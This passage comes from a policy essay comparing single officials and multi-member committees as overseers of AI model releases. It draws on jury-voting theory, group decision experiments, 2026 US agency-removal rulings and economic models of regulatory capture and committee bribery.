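Requiring unanimity can also lead to wrong decisions if members think carefully about when their votes matter. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) studied this problem in juries that must be unanimous to convict. The same reasoning applies to a committee that must be unanimous to release a model.

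Suppose that half of the models are dangerous and that the three reviewers consider the two errors equally bad. One reviewer has worrying evidence. Her refusal changes the outcome only if both of her colleagues approve the model. If they vote honestly, their approval means that both have reassuring evidence. With two reassuring findings and one worrying one, the odds are four to one that the model is safe, so she should approve it.

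Her colleagues can reason in the same way, and each approval then becomes weaker evidence of safety. The process settles where a reviewer with worrying evidence is indifferent between approving and refusing. In the worked example, she approves 29% of the time on a committee of three and 56% of the time on a committee of five. These are the resulting errors:

| Unanimous committee | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals |
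|---|---|---|
| Three members, voting honestly | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Three members, voting strategically | 7.9% | 37.0% |
| Five members, voting honestly | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| Five members, voting strategically | 11.1% | 37.2% |

A five-member committee deciding by simple majority would have a 5.8% rate for each type of error, lower than the strategic unanimous committee's rates. Its members would have no strategic reason to ignore their own evidence in this example, because a member's vote changes the outcome only when the other four are evenly split.

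In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six people did a task like a jury's. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) gives two good reasons not to apply this result mechanically. Real juries can end in a mistrial, and jurors talk to each other. If reviewers want the same thing and share their evidence before voting, they don't have to infer it from the votes. They can see that two of the three findings are reassuring and will approve the model under either rule.

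The other reason is that the reviewers in the example are less cautious than the rule they work under. If they thought a wrong approval was so bad that only three reassuring findings would justify a release, a reviewer with worrying evidence would refuse even if she knew that both colleagues would approve. A reviewer who expected to be blamed personally for approving might also refuse. Strategic voting is therefore most likely to undermine a unanimity rule when an institution imposes it on members who privately think it is too cautious.

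### Experiments with urns and interest rates

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, left its interest-rate committee believing that groups decide slowly. Blinder and Morgan (2000, *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*) tested this by having students, mostly from Princeton, make the same decisions alone and in groups of five.

In one experiment, a computer drew balls from an imaginary urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the players had to say which colour it was. They could watch up to 40 draws before answering. A correct answer earned 60 points, but players lost a point for each draw they waited after the change. Individuals were right 84.3% of the time and groups 89.3%.

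In the other experiment, students set the interest rate in a small simulated economy to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%, and had to notice and respond to a hidden shock. Individuals' first rate change was in the wrong direction 15.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for groups. Average scores were 85.3 for individuals and 88.3 for groups.

Groups erred less often than individuals in the urn experiment, but the improvement was far smaller than the jury theorem would predict. Individuals erred 15.7% of the time and groups of five erred 10.7% of the time. Five independent voters with the individuals' error rate, deciding by majority, would err only 3.0% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that all five members saw the same draws, so an unlucky run misled them all.

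Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much new data players waited for before deciding, and by that measure groups were no slower than individuals. Groups waited for 6.60 draws after the urn changed, compared with 6.40 for individuals, and for 2.30 periods in the simulated economy, compared with 2.45. Neither difference was statistically significant. However, Blinder and Morgan are "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. Similarly, a committee on AI releases might ask for no more tests than one officer would, but take weeks longer to decide because its members have to find a date when everyone can meet.

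In the urn experiment, groups that needed a majority were almost exactly as accurate (89.2%) as groups that needed unanimity (89.5%). Once three or four students agreed, the others usually agreed immediately. This is roughly what Coughlan's objection predicts for people who share their evidence and goals, but it could also be simple conformity. If it was conformity, the extra votes required for unanimity would offer little protection against error.

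In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan repeated the interest-rate experiment with 252 students at Berkeley. Groups again did better than individuals, scoring 86.6 against 81.1. After adjusting for ability, groups of eight scored only 1.3 points more than groups of four, so most of the gain came from the first few members. In some groups, the student who had scored highest alone served as leader, announcing decisions, breaking ties and earning double. These groups did no better than groups without a leader. This is some evidence that a strong chair does not improve a committee's accuracy, although a student appointed for twelve rounds has much less influence than a real chair who controls the agenda and staff.

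Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005), three Bank of England economists, ran a similar experiment with 170 students at the London School of Economics. In *Committees Versus Individuals*, they report an average score of 68 for committees of five and 41 for individuals. The gap partly reflects learning, because half of the individual rounds came at the start. In the last four rounds, when experienced players again decided alone, they averaged 51.

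Discussion did not help these committees. Those that could talk scored 67 and those that could only see each other's votes scored 69, which was not a significant difference. Judging by the final individual rounds, the committees did better than all their members except the best one. Lombardelli and colleagues point out that it may be hard to know in advance who that member is.

The most relevant result for AI in Lombardelli and colleagues' experiment may be that the 34 committees almost never failed badly. Some individuals lost control of the economy and finished with scores far below zero, but the worst negative score the paper reports for a committee is −1.8. The computer applied the median of the five votes, so one or two extreme choices could not prevail. If a few disastrous releases would cause most of the harm from AI, protection against a very bad judge could matter more than a few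 points of average accuracy.

These tasks resemble a release decision in that the players had to act on noisy evidence, waiting for more had a downside, and there was a correct answer they could not see. But the stakes were much lower (a wrong answer in the urn experiment cost 12 cents), and the players all wanted the same score. They also got their evidence free from a computer, not from someone with a stake in the result. Nobody had a 200-page file to read, so there was little opportunity to free ride on others' work.

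The students also saw their scores after every round and played dozens of times. A release committee may review only a few major models a year, and if it refuses one, it may never learn whether that model was safe. It would take a long time to find out whether its members err 20% of the time or 45%, or whether they err so often on a new kind of danger that adding members would make the decision worse.

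## Predictability: changes of personnel, changes of mind and inconsistent reasons

An overseer who rarely errs can still be hard to predict. A company that cannot foresee how its overseer will treat a new model does not know which safeguards to build or whether the model is worth training.

An overseer's decisions can be easier to predict than its reasons, or the reverse. If an officer refuses every model, her decisions are perfectly predictable, but a company learns nothing from them about what it would have to fix. An officer with well-known standards may have reasoning that is easy to follow, but her decision on a borderline model is still hard to predict. A collective body's decisions seem easier to predict than a single officer's, because one change of personnel usually affects them less. Its reasons are harder to predict, because a majority can agree on a result without agreeing on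 why.

### How far one replacement moves a decision

Suppose models have risk levels from 1 to 5, and each overseer approves any model up to the highest level she tolerates. Five committee members tolerate levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A model needs three votes, so the committee releases models up to level 3, the median tolerance. Then the strictest member retires, and a second person who tolerates level 5 replaces her. The tolerances are now 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the median is 4. Level 4 models now get three votes instead of two, so the committee releases them, but its decisions on all other models stay the same.

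If a sole head who tolerates only level 1 is replaced by one who tolerates up to level 5, models at four of the five levels will be approved instead of refused.

That is the largest change a sole head can produce, so it is fairer to compare averages. If the old and new heads are each equally likely to tolerate any level, replacing one with the other moves policy by 1.6 levels on average. Replacing a randomly chosen member of the committee with a newcomer who is equally likely to tolerate any level moves the median by about 0.5 levels on average, and never by more than one.

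The committee does have more vacancies. If another level 5 member replaces the one who tolerates level 2, the median reaches 5 after only two appointments. Staggered terms therefore slow a determined appointer but don't stop her. They also give companies some warning, since anyone can look up when the next seat falls vacant.

Groups reduce the effect of individual changes of mind in much the same way. Suppose a reviewer's tolerance on a given day is equally likely to be at her usual level, one level higher or one level lower. A sole reviewer departs from her usual standard about 67% of the time. If five such reviewers have the same usual level and vary independently, their median departs from it 42% of the time. The benefit disappears if the same event, such as an alarming news story, shifts all five reviewers' tolerance together.

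The committee's steadiness depends on two further conditions. One is that its members hold a spread of views. If three members tolerate level 2 and the other two tolerate level 5, replacing one of the three with someone who tolerates level 5 moves the median from 2 to 5. A commission split three to two between parties that disagree sharply may shift this abruptly.

The other condition is majority rule. Under unanimity the strictest member sets the limit, so if five members all tolerate level 5, replacing one with a person who tolerates level 1 moves the limit from 5 to 1. Replacing a sole head who tolerates level 5 with the same person would move it just as far. An institution that adopts unanimity to prevent wrong approvals therefore also makes its policy depend heavily on its strictest member.

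### A majority whose reasons do not add up

Suppose a committee of three agrees to release a model only if the company's evaluations are adequate and its safeguards are sufficient. The members vote as follows.

| | Evaluations adequate? | Safeguards sufficient? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

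Each member is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by affirming both conditions for release and then refusing to release the model. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A company that read the committee's findings would have expected approval. After the refusal, it would not know what to fix, because a majority had found nothing wrong with either the evaluations or the safeguards.

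The inconsistency can also build up over time. The committee might accept a type of evaluation in January and a type of safeguard in March, each by two votes to one, and then in May refuse a model that had both. Anyone who had relied on the two earlier decisions could reasonably complain.

List and Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that better vote-counting cannot remove the problem entirely. They considered methods that accept any consistent set of individual views, give all members equal weight, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question. No such method can guarantee that the group's judgements will always be complete and consistent.

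A committee can avoid the problem by giving up the last of those requirements and treating the final question differently from the others. It votes on the evaluations and on the safeguards, and those two results decide whether it releases the model. In the example, the committee releases the model under this issue-by-issue procedure but refuses if it votes directly on release.

The choice of procedure also affects the rate of errors. Suppose each member judges each of the two questions correctly 80% of the time, and that all of these judgements are independent. The dilemma then arises for about 10% of the models that meet both conditions, so it is hardly a freak result. The two procedures compare like this:

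| Error | Vote on the conclusion | Vote issue by issue |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a model that meets both conditions | 29.5% | 19.7% |
| Approving a model with adequate evaluations but insufficient safeguards | 6.9% | 9.3% |

Voting on the conclusion is more cautious, because a member who doubts either condition votes against release. But voting issue by issue is better for predictability. A company gets findings it can rely on next time and, if refused, learns which condition it failed.

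Under issue-by-issue voting, however, members may vote insincerely. Member B wants the committee to refuse the model because of its safeguards. If she sees that she will lose the vote on safeguards, she can still get a refusal by voting that the evaluations are inadequate, although she thinks they are adequate. The committee's reasons would then be consistent but false, which is arguably worse for a company trying to learn from them. The committee also needs to fix its procedure in advance, because a chair who can choose between the two procedures after hearing everyone's views can choose the outcome.

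A single overseer faces the dilemma only if her own beliefs conflict. If she accepts the evaluations and the safeguards but still refuses, her superiors can ask her what else was wrong, and she cannot blame the votes of colleagues. A sole overseer therefore has an advantage in giving consistent reasons for as long as she stays in office, though her successor may reason quite differently.

### One director and five commissioners

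The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau illustrates how far one appointment can move an agency. Its acting director in 2026, Russell Vought, told a committee of the House of Representatives that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" (Law360, *'Bind Our Agency'*). The administration had tried to dismiss nearly two-thirds of the staff, but an appeals court blocked the attempt in June (Berry, 2026, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*). In July a judge approved an agreement between the bureau and its union that put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

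Even the same president's next director might change course. Law360's *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels* reports that the president's nominee told senators he had an "open mind" about how many workers the bureau needs. A lender trying to predict the bureau's policy therefore has to predict one person's views, and perhaps who that person will be. Any stability the staff had came from judges and a union contesting the cuts.

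A sole head's decisions may also be easier to undo. Romano's *Does Agency Structure Affect Agency Decisionmaking?* compares the bureau's early years with three commissions that had similar jobs. An American agency can make a binding rule by notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to the serious ones. Courts can review the rule, and a later head must repeat the process to reverse it. The agency can instead issue guidance, an advisory statement of its policy or its reading of the law, which a new head can withdraw fairly easily.

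| Agency | Leadership | Significant actions taken by notice and comment |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | One director | 25% |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission | Commission | 50% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Commission | 58% |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Commission | 58% |

Romano tested whether the bureau was under more time pressure than the other agencies and found that it was not. The law that created it set 16 deadlines for its rules, compared with 41 for the futures commission and 69 for the securities commission. She concludes that the bureau's design backfired on the Democrats who chose it. They wanted its policies to survive a change of government, but it relied heavily on policies that a successor could cancel.

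The comparison cannot isolate the effect of having one head, because the bureau also had its own funding, outside the annual budget that Congress controls. Romano treats the two features together as insulation from Congress. Her figures for the bureau run from 2011 to 2016, mostly under its first director, so they may partly reflect his preferences. But her explanation is plausible. Unlike a single director, a commission's majority has to persuade colleagues from the other party or face their published dissents, which a court may use against a badly reasoned rule.

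The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has the opposite design. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, so on average a term ends about every 17 months, and no more than three may belong to one party. That should make its policy steadier than the bureau's, but events in early 2025 suggest the difference was smaller than the statute implies.

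When President Trump took office in January, the commission had three Democrats and two Republicans. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), he named a new chair on his first day, and the old chair resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. That left two members from each party and a vacancy for the president to fill, so he needed only one Senate confirmation, and no dismissals, to gain a majority. The median member had been a Democrat and would soon be a Republican, because on a polarised committee replacing one member can move the median from one party to the other.

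In March 2025 the president dismissed the two remaining Democrats. Had they stayed, they could still have published dissents, and their terms would have run into later years.

### Dismissal at will and the Federal Reserve exception

Rebecca Slaughter, one of the dismissed commissioners, sued. The statute allowed the president to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he had alleged none of these. He had told her that her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit on removal.

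The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to the president, and that the commission uses that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the government. It concluded that anyone who uses the president's power must answer to him, so he must be able to dismiss them at will. Chief Justice Roberts quoted Hamilton's warning that shared executive power conceals faults, so the ruling rests partly on the argument about blame.

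Justice Sotomayor's dissent relied heavily on stability. She argued that the commission's other features depended on protection from dismissal. Without it, a president can defeat the party-balance rule by dismissing every member of the other party, and can end a fixed term whenever he likes. He could even dismiss every commissioner but the chair, leaving a single-headed agency. She also argued that companies had planned their affairs on the understanding that some decisions would depend more on expertise and law than on political favour.

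The example of the five committee members supports her. If the president can dismiss members at will, he doesn't have to wait for the strictest to retire. Dismissing the two strictest leaves tolerances of 3, 4 and 5, which moves the median to 4 before the Senate confirms any replacements. He may not have to dismiss anybody, since members who want to keep their posts have a reason to vote as he wishes. All five can then change position at once, as a sole head would.

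The Supreme Court accepted this last argument for one institution, the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day, five justices refused to let the president remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board while her lawsuit continues. The board's seven governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". He had tried to dismiss Cook in August 2025 over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. No president had previously tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history.

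The majority held that Cook was entitled to see the evidence and respond before losing her post. It also set a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. Without that threshold, Roberts wrote, any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would vote with that in mind. He justified treating the Federal Reserve differently by pointing out that the country's first national banks had also been independent of the president.

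The two rulings show how hard a group's reasons can be to follow. Only two of the nine justices, Roberts and Kavanaugh, joined both majorities and so voted for the combination that is now the law. The other seven each dissented from one ruling. Three of the four dissenters in Cook's case objected mainly to deciding so much so early, but one of them, Justice Barrett, also saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Lawyers must now guess which other agencies, if any, resemble the early national banks closely enough to qualify for the exception.

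The exception is also weaker than it may look. The Court did not decide whether the president has good cause to remove Cook, and it left the meaning of "cause" largely open, so he could try again with better procedure. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* concludes that the ruling only partly protects the central bank.

For other federal commissions, the argument that several members with staggered terms keep policy steady now has little force. A president still needs the Senate's consent to appoint permanent replacements, and may lose some support by publicly dismissing a member. Procedure may now do more than tenure to keep policy stable, because a commission must still go through notice and comment to reverse a rule made that way, whoever its members are.

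Congress could add a supermajority requirement to those procedures, as the Congressional Research Service suggests, so that a commission would need at least one vote from the minority party to act. How much this would steady AI oversight depends on what happens when the commission does not act. If companies need four votes out of five to release a model, a president who dismisses the dissenters cannot get a release approved, because too few members are left. But if companies may release models unless the commission objects, the same dismissals would leave it unable to block any release.

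The ruling may make the government easier to predict in one respect, because the president's priorities are now a better guide to what every agency will do. But it also means several agencies can act against the same company at once. Justice Gorsuch, who voted with the majority in Slaughter's case, warned that a business out of favour with the White House might escape one agency's investigation only to face another agency's new rule.

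*Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the powers of the US president, so it does not prevent an AI company or another country from giving members of an oversight body fixed terms and protection from dismissal. The original argument for staggered terms still holds for those bodies, provided that their members have a range of views.

### American control of AI releases in 2026

In 2026, it was hard to predict how the US government would treat the most capable AI models or what reasons it would give. The executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, according to *The Many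 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

A company reading the order on 3 June would have had little reason to expect a forced withdrawal, since the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. By the autumn it could have guessed that officials might intervene when a model was unusually powerful. It still could not have worked out how powerful a model had to be to prompt intervention, or what would satisfy the officials. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). AI companies at least publish their own safety frameworks, however often they revise them.

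This may have happened because the wrong kind of body was deciding. The Commerce Department has a single head, whom the president can dismiss, so it could impose and end the controls without a vote. A commission might well have moved more slowly, and a dissenting member might have publicly explained the disagreement.

But a change of personnel cannot be the main explanation, because the withdrawal and the return took place under the same president within three weeks. Having more deciders would not have helped much either without a published standard. Suppose a company has a level 3 model, and the highest level the overseer will tolerate is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 5. A sole head has a 60% chance of approving the model. A committee of five, whose members' tolerances are just as unknown and independent of one another, has a 68% chance. If the overseer publishes a limit of level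 3 and keeps to it, the company can be nearly certain of approval from either.

Most of the unpredictability therefore seems to come from a lack of rules. The choice between a single head and a commission still affects whether rules get written and whether they last. Romano's figures suggest that a sole head may be less inclined to make rules that bind a successor, and a limit that one official can withdraw overnight is little use to a company whose model takes months to train. A single head who had to publish the standard, give reasons for each decision under it, and go through notice and comment to change it would probably have been easier to predict in 2026 than a five-member commission with an unpublished framework.

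## Capture: whether one overseer or a group is easier to win over

Capture can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may not prevent another. For example, an overseer with clear, published rules can still apply them in favour of the wrong people.

### Payment, outlook and patronage

The hope of a well-paid job can win over an official just as a bribe can, even if nobody promises anything. A safety official who wants to join an AI company in two years has a reason not to annoy it now. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) report that ordinary members of US commissions have been leaving their posts sooner, and argue that this reduces the commissions' experience and insulation from politics. Members who leave sooner probably also start thinking about their next employer sooner.

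An overseer can also come to share the industry's outlook without personally gaining from doing so. She may have trained with the people she oversees and may depend on them for information. This dependence is strong in AI because the developer usually controls access to the model and runs many of the tests. Bans on gifts and later employment do little to prevent this kind of capture, since the overseer believes she is doing her job. Standards committees are particularly at risk because many of their members work for the industry.

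The third source of pressure is whoever appoints and dismisses the overseer. The Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* counts 20 legally protected board and commission members whom President Trump dismissed or tried to dismiss in just over a year. He also dismissed 16 Democrats from 11 bodies with party-balance rules. An elected president has a legitimate claim to set policy, so political control becomes capture only when he uses it to serve a narrow interest, for example by getting a donor's model approved.

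Capture can lead to strict decisions as well as lenient ones, because established firms sometimes want heavier regulation to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a volume of research on capture, call it "corrosive capture" when an industry instead pushes for weaker regulation, and they think this is probably now much more common. A large AI developer might want either easy tests for its own models or tests so expensive that smaller rivals could not afford them.

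Abuse of office differs from capture because the overseer uses her power for her own ends, not someone else's. She might, for example, refuse to approve a former employer's model as punishment. The distinction matters because some protections against capture, such as shielding an official from pressure, also make her harder to stop if she abuses her power.

### The argument from numbers

The usual argument for a group is that a company has to win over more people. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning over each official, independently of the others. It would then win over a sole overseer 30% of the time, a majority of a three-member group 21.6% of the time, and all three members 2.7% of the time.

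This argument uses the same arithmetic as the jury theorem and has the same weaknesses. The committee is easier to capture than a sole overseer if the company has a better than even chance of winning over each official, and members who previously worked at the same two AI companies may well be won over together.

The calculation also assumes that the company's chance of winning over each member is fixed. A clever company would design its bribes around the voting rule, which can reverse the result.

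### How to bribe a committee for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider can sometimes control a committee's vote at no cost. In the paper's 2004 version, the example is a property developer who wants three neighbours to vote for a sale that would hurt them all. The same reasoning applies to a committee of three that decides by majority whether to release an AI model.

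Suppose that each member would suffer a loss of 100 if the model were released, so all three would normally vote no. The company makes each of them the same promise. It will pay 1 for a yes vote, and a further 100 if that vote turns out to be pivotal. Here is what one member gets:

| How the other two vote | She votes no | She votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 1 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | 1 (a loss of 100, then payments of 100 and 1) |
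| Both yes | −100 | −99 |

Voting yes leaves her better off by 1 whatever the others do. The other members have the same offer and reason the same way, so all three vote yes. No vote is pivotal, because the other two would have been enough. The company keeps its promises and pays 3 in total for a decision that loses the members 300.

A sole officer with the same preferences always decides the outcome, so the company would have to pay her more than 100. If the release were worth only 50 to the company, it would bribe the committee but not her.

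The trick works for larger committees and for any voting rule short of unanimity. The company only has to make the offer to at least one more member than the number of votes it needs. A lopsided vote for release is therefore no evidence that the members voted freely. The briber deliberately creates a situation like the one in the mouse experiment, where people in groups took the money more readily when they doubted that their own refusal would save the mice.

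Members can't protect themselves by promising each other to vote no, because each still gains by breaking the promise. A binding contract would protect them, such as one that requires anyone who votes yes to pay the others a large sum. Most committees don't make such contracts, but Dal Bó suggests that disciplined political parties may serve a similar purpose.

### What the trick depends on

The result depends on several strong assumptions. Only one outsider offers bribes, and that outsider can see how everyone voted and pay accordingly. Each member trusts the outsider to pay a large sum if that member's vote proves decisive. Members care about the outcome and the money, but not about having personally voted for something bad.

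The price depends heavily on these assumptions. The table gives the approximate cost of getting the model released if each decider would lose 100 from its release.

| Who decides | What the company can offer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | Payment for approval | 100 |
| Three by majority, open votes | Extra payment for a pivotal vote | Almost nothing |
| Three by majority, open votes | The same payment for any yes vote | 200 |
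| Three by majority, secret votes | Payment if the model is released | 200 |
| Three, unanimous | Payment for approval | 300 |

With a secret ballot, the company cannot tell whose vote was decisive and can pay only according to the result. It then has to compensate two members in full, so the committee costs twice as much to win over as the officer. But secrecy also makes it harder to tell who is to blame for a bad decision.

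Open votes can protect a committee if members suffer personally for voting badly. Suppose that a yes vote damages a member's reputation, whatever the outcome, and that she values the loss at 20. With the pivotal-vote offer, the company must now pay each of the three members 20, or 60 in total. A sole officer would want 120, made up of 100 for the release and 20 for her reputation. If the personal loss is more than 50, the committee becomes more expensive to win over than the officer.

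At a personal cost of 200 or more, open votes are as expensive to buy as secret ones, and they also let the public replace the members who voted badly and keep the rest. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless members face strong pressure from people who can judge their votes well. He suggests this is why elections use secret ballots while legislatures vote in public. A committee on AI releases may not meet his condition, because few outsiders can tell whether a vote on a pathogen evaluation was good. Publishing the votes might protect the committee only if competent scientists paid attention to them.

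Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, found that a company can win over a committee cheaply with simple offers. It doesn't need a clause about pivotal votes, which an AI company seems unlikely to put in a contract. In their example, a briber needs two votes out of three and pays a fixed amount for each yes vote. Only each member knows how much she dislikes the proposal. On the scale used above, her loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100.

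To be certain of winning over two members, the briber has to offer each of them 100, or 200 in total, in case both have the greatest possible loss. Approaching all three is cheaper, because each member then weighs the bribe against her loss multiplied by the chance that her vote decides the outcome. If members vote yes whenever their loss is below a fraction *v* of the maximum, that chance is 2*v*(1 − *v*). The expected loss for a member exactly at the cutoff is then 2*v*²(1 − *v*) of the maximum, which is never more than 8/27, or about 30. A bribe slightly above that amount wins over all three members, at a total cost of about 89. The briber would have to offer 100 to be certain of winning over a sole officer with an equally uncertain loss.

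In a version that seems more realistic, Louis-Sidois and Musolff describe a chief executive who wants the board to decide in his favour. If the directors expect the decision to pass anyway, small favours may be enough to win them over. The model applies equally well to a company's safety committee, and nobody would need to do anything that looked like bribery.

### Making a committee expensive

Both models suggest that unanimity is the best protection, since it makes every approval pivotal. Name-Correa and Yildirim (2016) base their case for committees on this in *A Capture Theory of Committees*. They assume that every expert can tell for certain whether a project is good, so one expert would be enough if there were no bribery. They show that it may still be worth appointing several, each with a veto, to make bribery unprofitable.

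More members raise the price because the company has more people to pay and has to satisfy the least corruptible of them without knowing who that is. The number of members needed depends on the company's stake in approval multiplied by the experts' average corruptibility, divided by how good or bad the project could be. If this ratio is 9 and all the experts are equally corruptible, the committee needs nine members. If corruptibility varies widely between experts (following an exponential distribution in their example), three are enough. In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of their paper, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) also found that diversity among members makes a committee more expensive to buy when approval requires a large majority.

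Name-Correa and Yildirim consider two further defences. The first is to hide who the members are, as academic journals do with reviewers, so that the company does not know whom to approach. But if nobody can see the committee, the appointer is tempted to save money by appointing only one person. Announcing the committee's size but not its members' names avoids this. The second defence is to make members write a demanding report to justify each approval, which raises the bribe they would want.

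These models leave out two drawbacks of requiring unanimity. It blocks many safe AI models, and it protects against capture only by those who want a release approved. A competitor who wants to stop a release needs to win over just one member, whether the group has three or nine, so a larger group makes this easier.

Threats are cheaper than bribes under any voting rule because, as Name-Correa and Yildirim point out, a bribe has to be paid when the project goes through, while a threat that works never has to be carried out. This helps explain why a political patron is so hard to resist. A president or chief executive who can dismiss all five members at will can pressure them all without paying anything.

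### Dividing the work between regulators

Another approach is to split the work between separate regulators. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models regulators who are willing to collude with a firm and finds that dividing tasks and information among them can limit the harm.

As a simplified example, suppose an AI model has failed its test for help with pathogens. Hiding this is worth 10 to the company if the model passed its hacking test, but only 6 if it failed that too, because it may then be blocked anyway. A regulator who sees both results can demand 10 for her silence when hiding the failure is worth 10. A regulator who sees only the pathogen result has to guess. If the two cases are equally likely, demanding 10 works half the time and brings in 5 on average, while demanding 6 always works. He therefore asks for 6, and his employer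 can keep him honest with a smaller reward.

The result depends on the regulators making offers that the firm accepts whatever its circumstances, as the regulator who asks for 6 does. It also depends on each regulator not knowing what the others know. This secrecy conflicts with the advice for reducing errors, since regulators who share their findings will understand a model's risks better. Dividing the work may also make oversight diffuse.

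### The case against commissions, and the reply

In 2019 the legal scholars Ganesh Sitaraman and Ariel Dobkin argued that new American agencies should have a single director by default. They treat the number of directors as a separate question from independence. Their main reasons are that a single director carries out the agency's mandate better and is easier to hold responsible when the agency fails.

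Much of Sitaraman and Dobkin's case answers defenders of commissions. Some defenders admit that commissions are inefficient but say this protects liberty, because a slow agency is less able to interfere with people. Sitaraman and Dobkin call this argument a fallacy. One problem is that an agency that is slow to restrict an AI company is just as slow to protect the people the company's models might harm.

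They also doubt that the history of commissions tells us much. Commissions began by deciding cases, somewhat like courts, whereas modern agencies do much of their work by writing general rules. *CFPB Commission Structure Proposals* (2016), a post on Credit Slips, a blog about credit and bankruptcy law, argues that it made sense for several people to set railway rates together, but that Congress went on creating commissions for other purposes partly because they offered more jobs to hand out. If so, the number of commissions is poor evidence that they resist capture. The distinction between cases and rules is a weaker argument for a single director in AI oversight, because deciding whether to release a particular model is more like deciding a case.

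Dissent is probably the most important issue for capture. A member who thinks her colleagues are favouring a company can say so publicly, which alerts legislators and courts. Sitaraman and Dobkin accept that such dissent can be valuable but think it is greatly overrated, especially now that the parties are so polarised. If the minority members object to almost everything, outsiders cannot tell a warning about capture from ordinary party disagreement. More than half of the federal government's multi-member agencies have rules that limit one party to a bare majority, according to *Partisan Balance with Bite*, so in many of them dissent is likely to follow party lines.

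Sitaraman and Dobkin suggest that commissions may suffer more from industry capture than single directors do. When Congress was designing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Center for Responsible Lending (2010), a consumer group, wanted a strong single director to keep the agency "free from industry influence and costly delays".

In the same debate, the Mercatus Center's *The CFPB Should Be a Bipartisan Commission* argues the opposite, that members with different opinions help keep an agency from being captured by any industry or ideology. Its example is Kara Stein, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission who objected to the agency granting waivers to firms after enforcement cases. The chair disagreed with her, but the commission went on to grant fewer waivers. This is good evidence that dissent can work, but it is only one case, and the dissenter wanted the agency to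 be stricter.

Mercatus also accused the bureau's first director of abusing his power and called for a check on him. The two organisations may therefore agree more than they seem to about what a commission does. Mercatus thought a single director had been too hard on lenders, and the other organisation feared that a commission would go easier on them. They disagree mainly about whether the director was protecting consumers or overreaching.

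Elizabeth Warren, who first proposed the consumer bureau, later proposed an anticorruption agency with a single director. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Senator Warren's Proposed Anticorruption Agency Should Be Headed By a Multi-Member Commission* objects that the director might be reluctant to investigate the president who appointed her, which would be capture by a patron, or might stay on under the next president and pursue him unfairly, which would be abuse of office. Members of a commission could check each other in both cases. The post also recommends non-renewable terms, which would be sensible for a single director too, so that nobody has to please the president to keep the job.

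Public Knowledge's *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* answers the criticism of dissent by pointing out that minority members can ask awkward questions at public meetings, demand information from staff and pass it on to Congress. These powers may matter more than the vote. If a company has won over four members out of five, the fifth cannot stop a release, but she can still reveal that the test results were poor. A single overseer has no colleague with the same access who could do this.

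How much a minority member can reveal depends on the chair, who usually controls the staff and the agenda, as Phillips found. A company that wants a commission to do nothing may therefore need to win over only the chair. Members also depend on documents that the chair's staff prepare. On the Notice & Comment blog, a former agency lawyer recalls advising staff economists several times to rewrite analyses that did not sufficiently justify the policy already chosen. He suggests giving each member enough staff of their own, which would also make a dissent better informed.

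### What the empirical work finds

There is little direct evidence on whether commissions or single-headed agencies are captured more often. Capture is hard to observe, and the two differ in many other ways.

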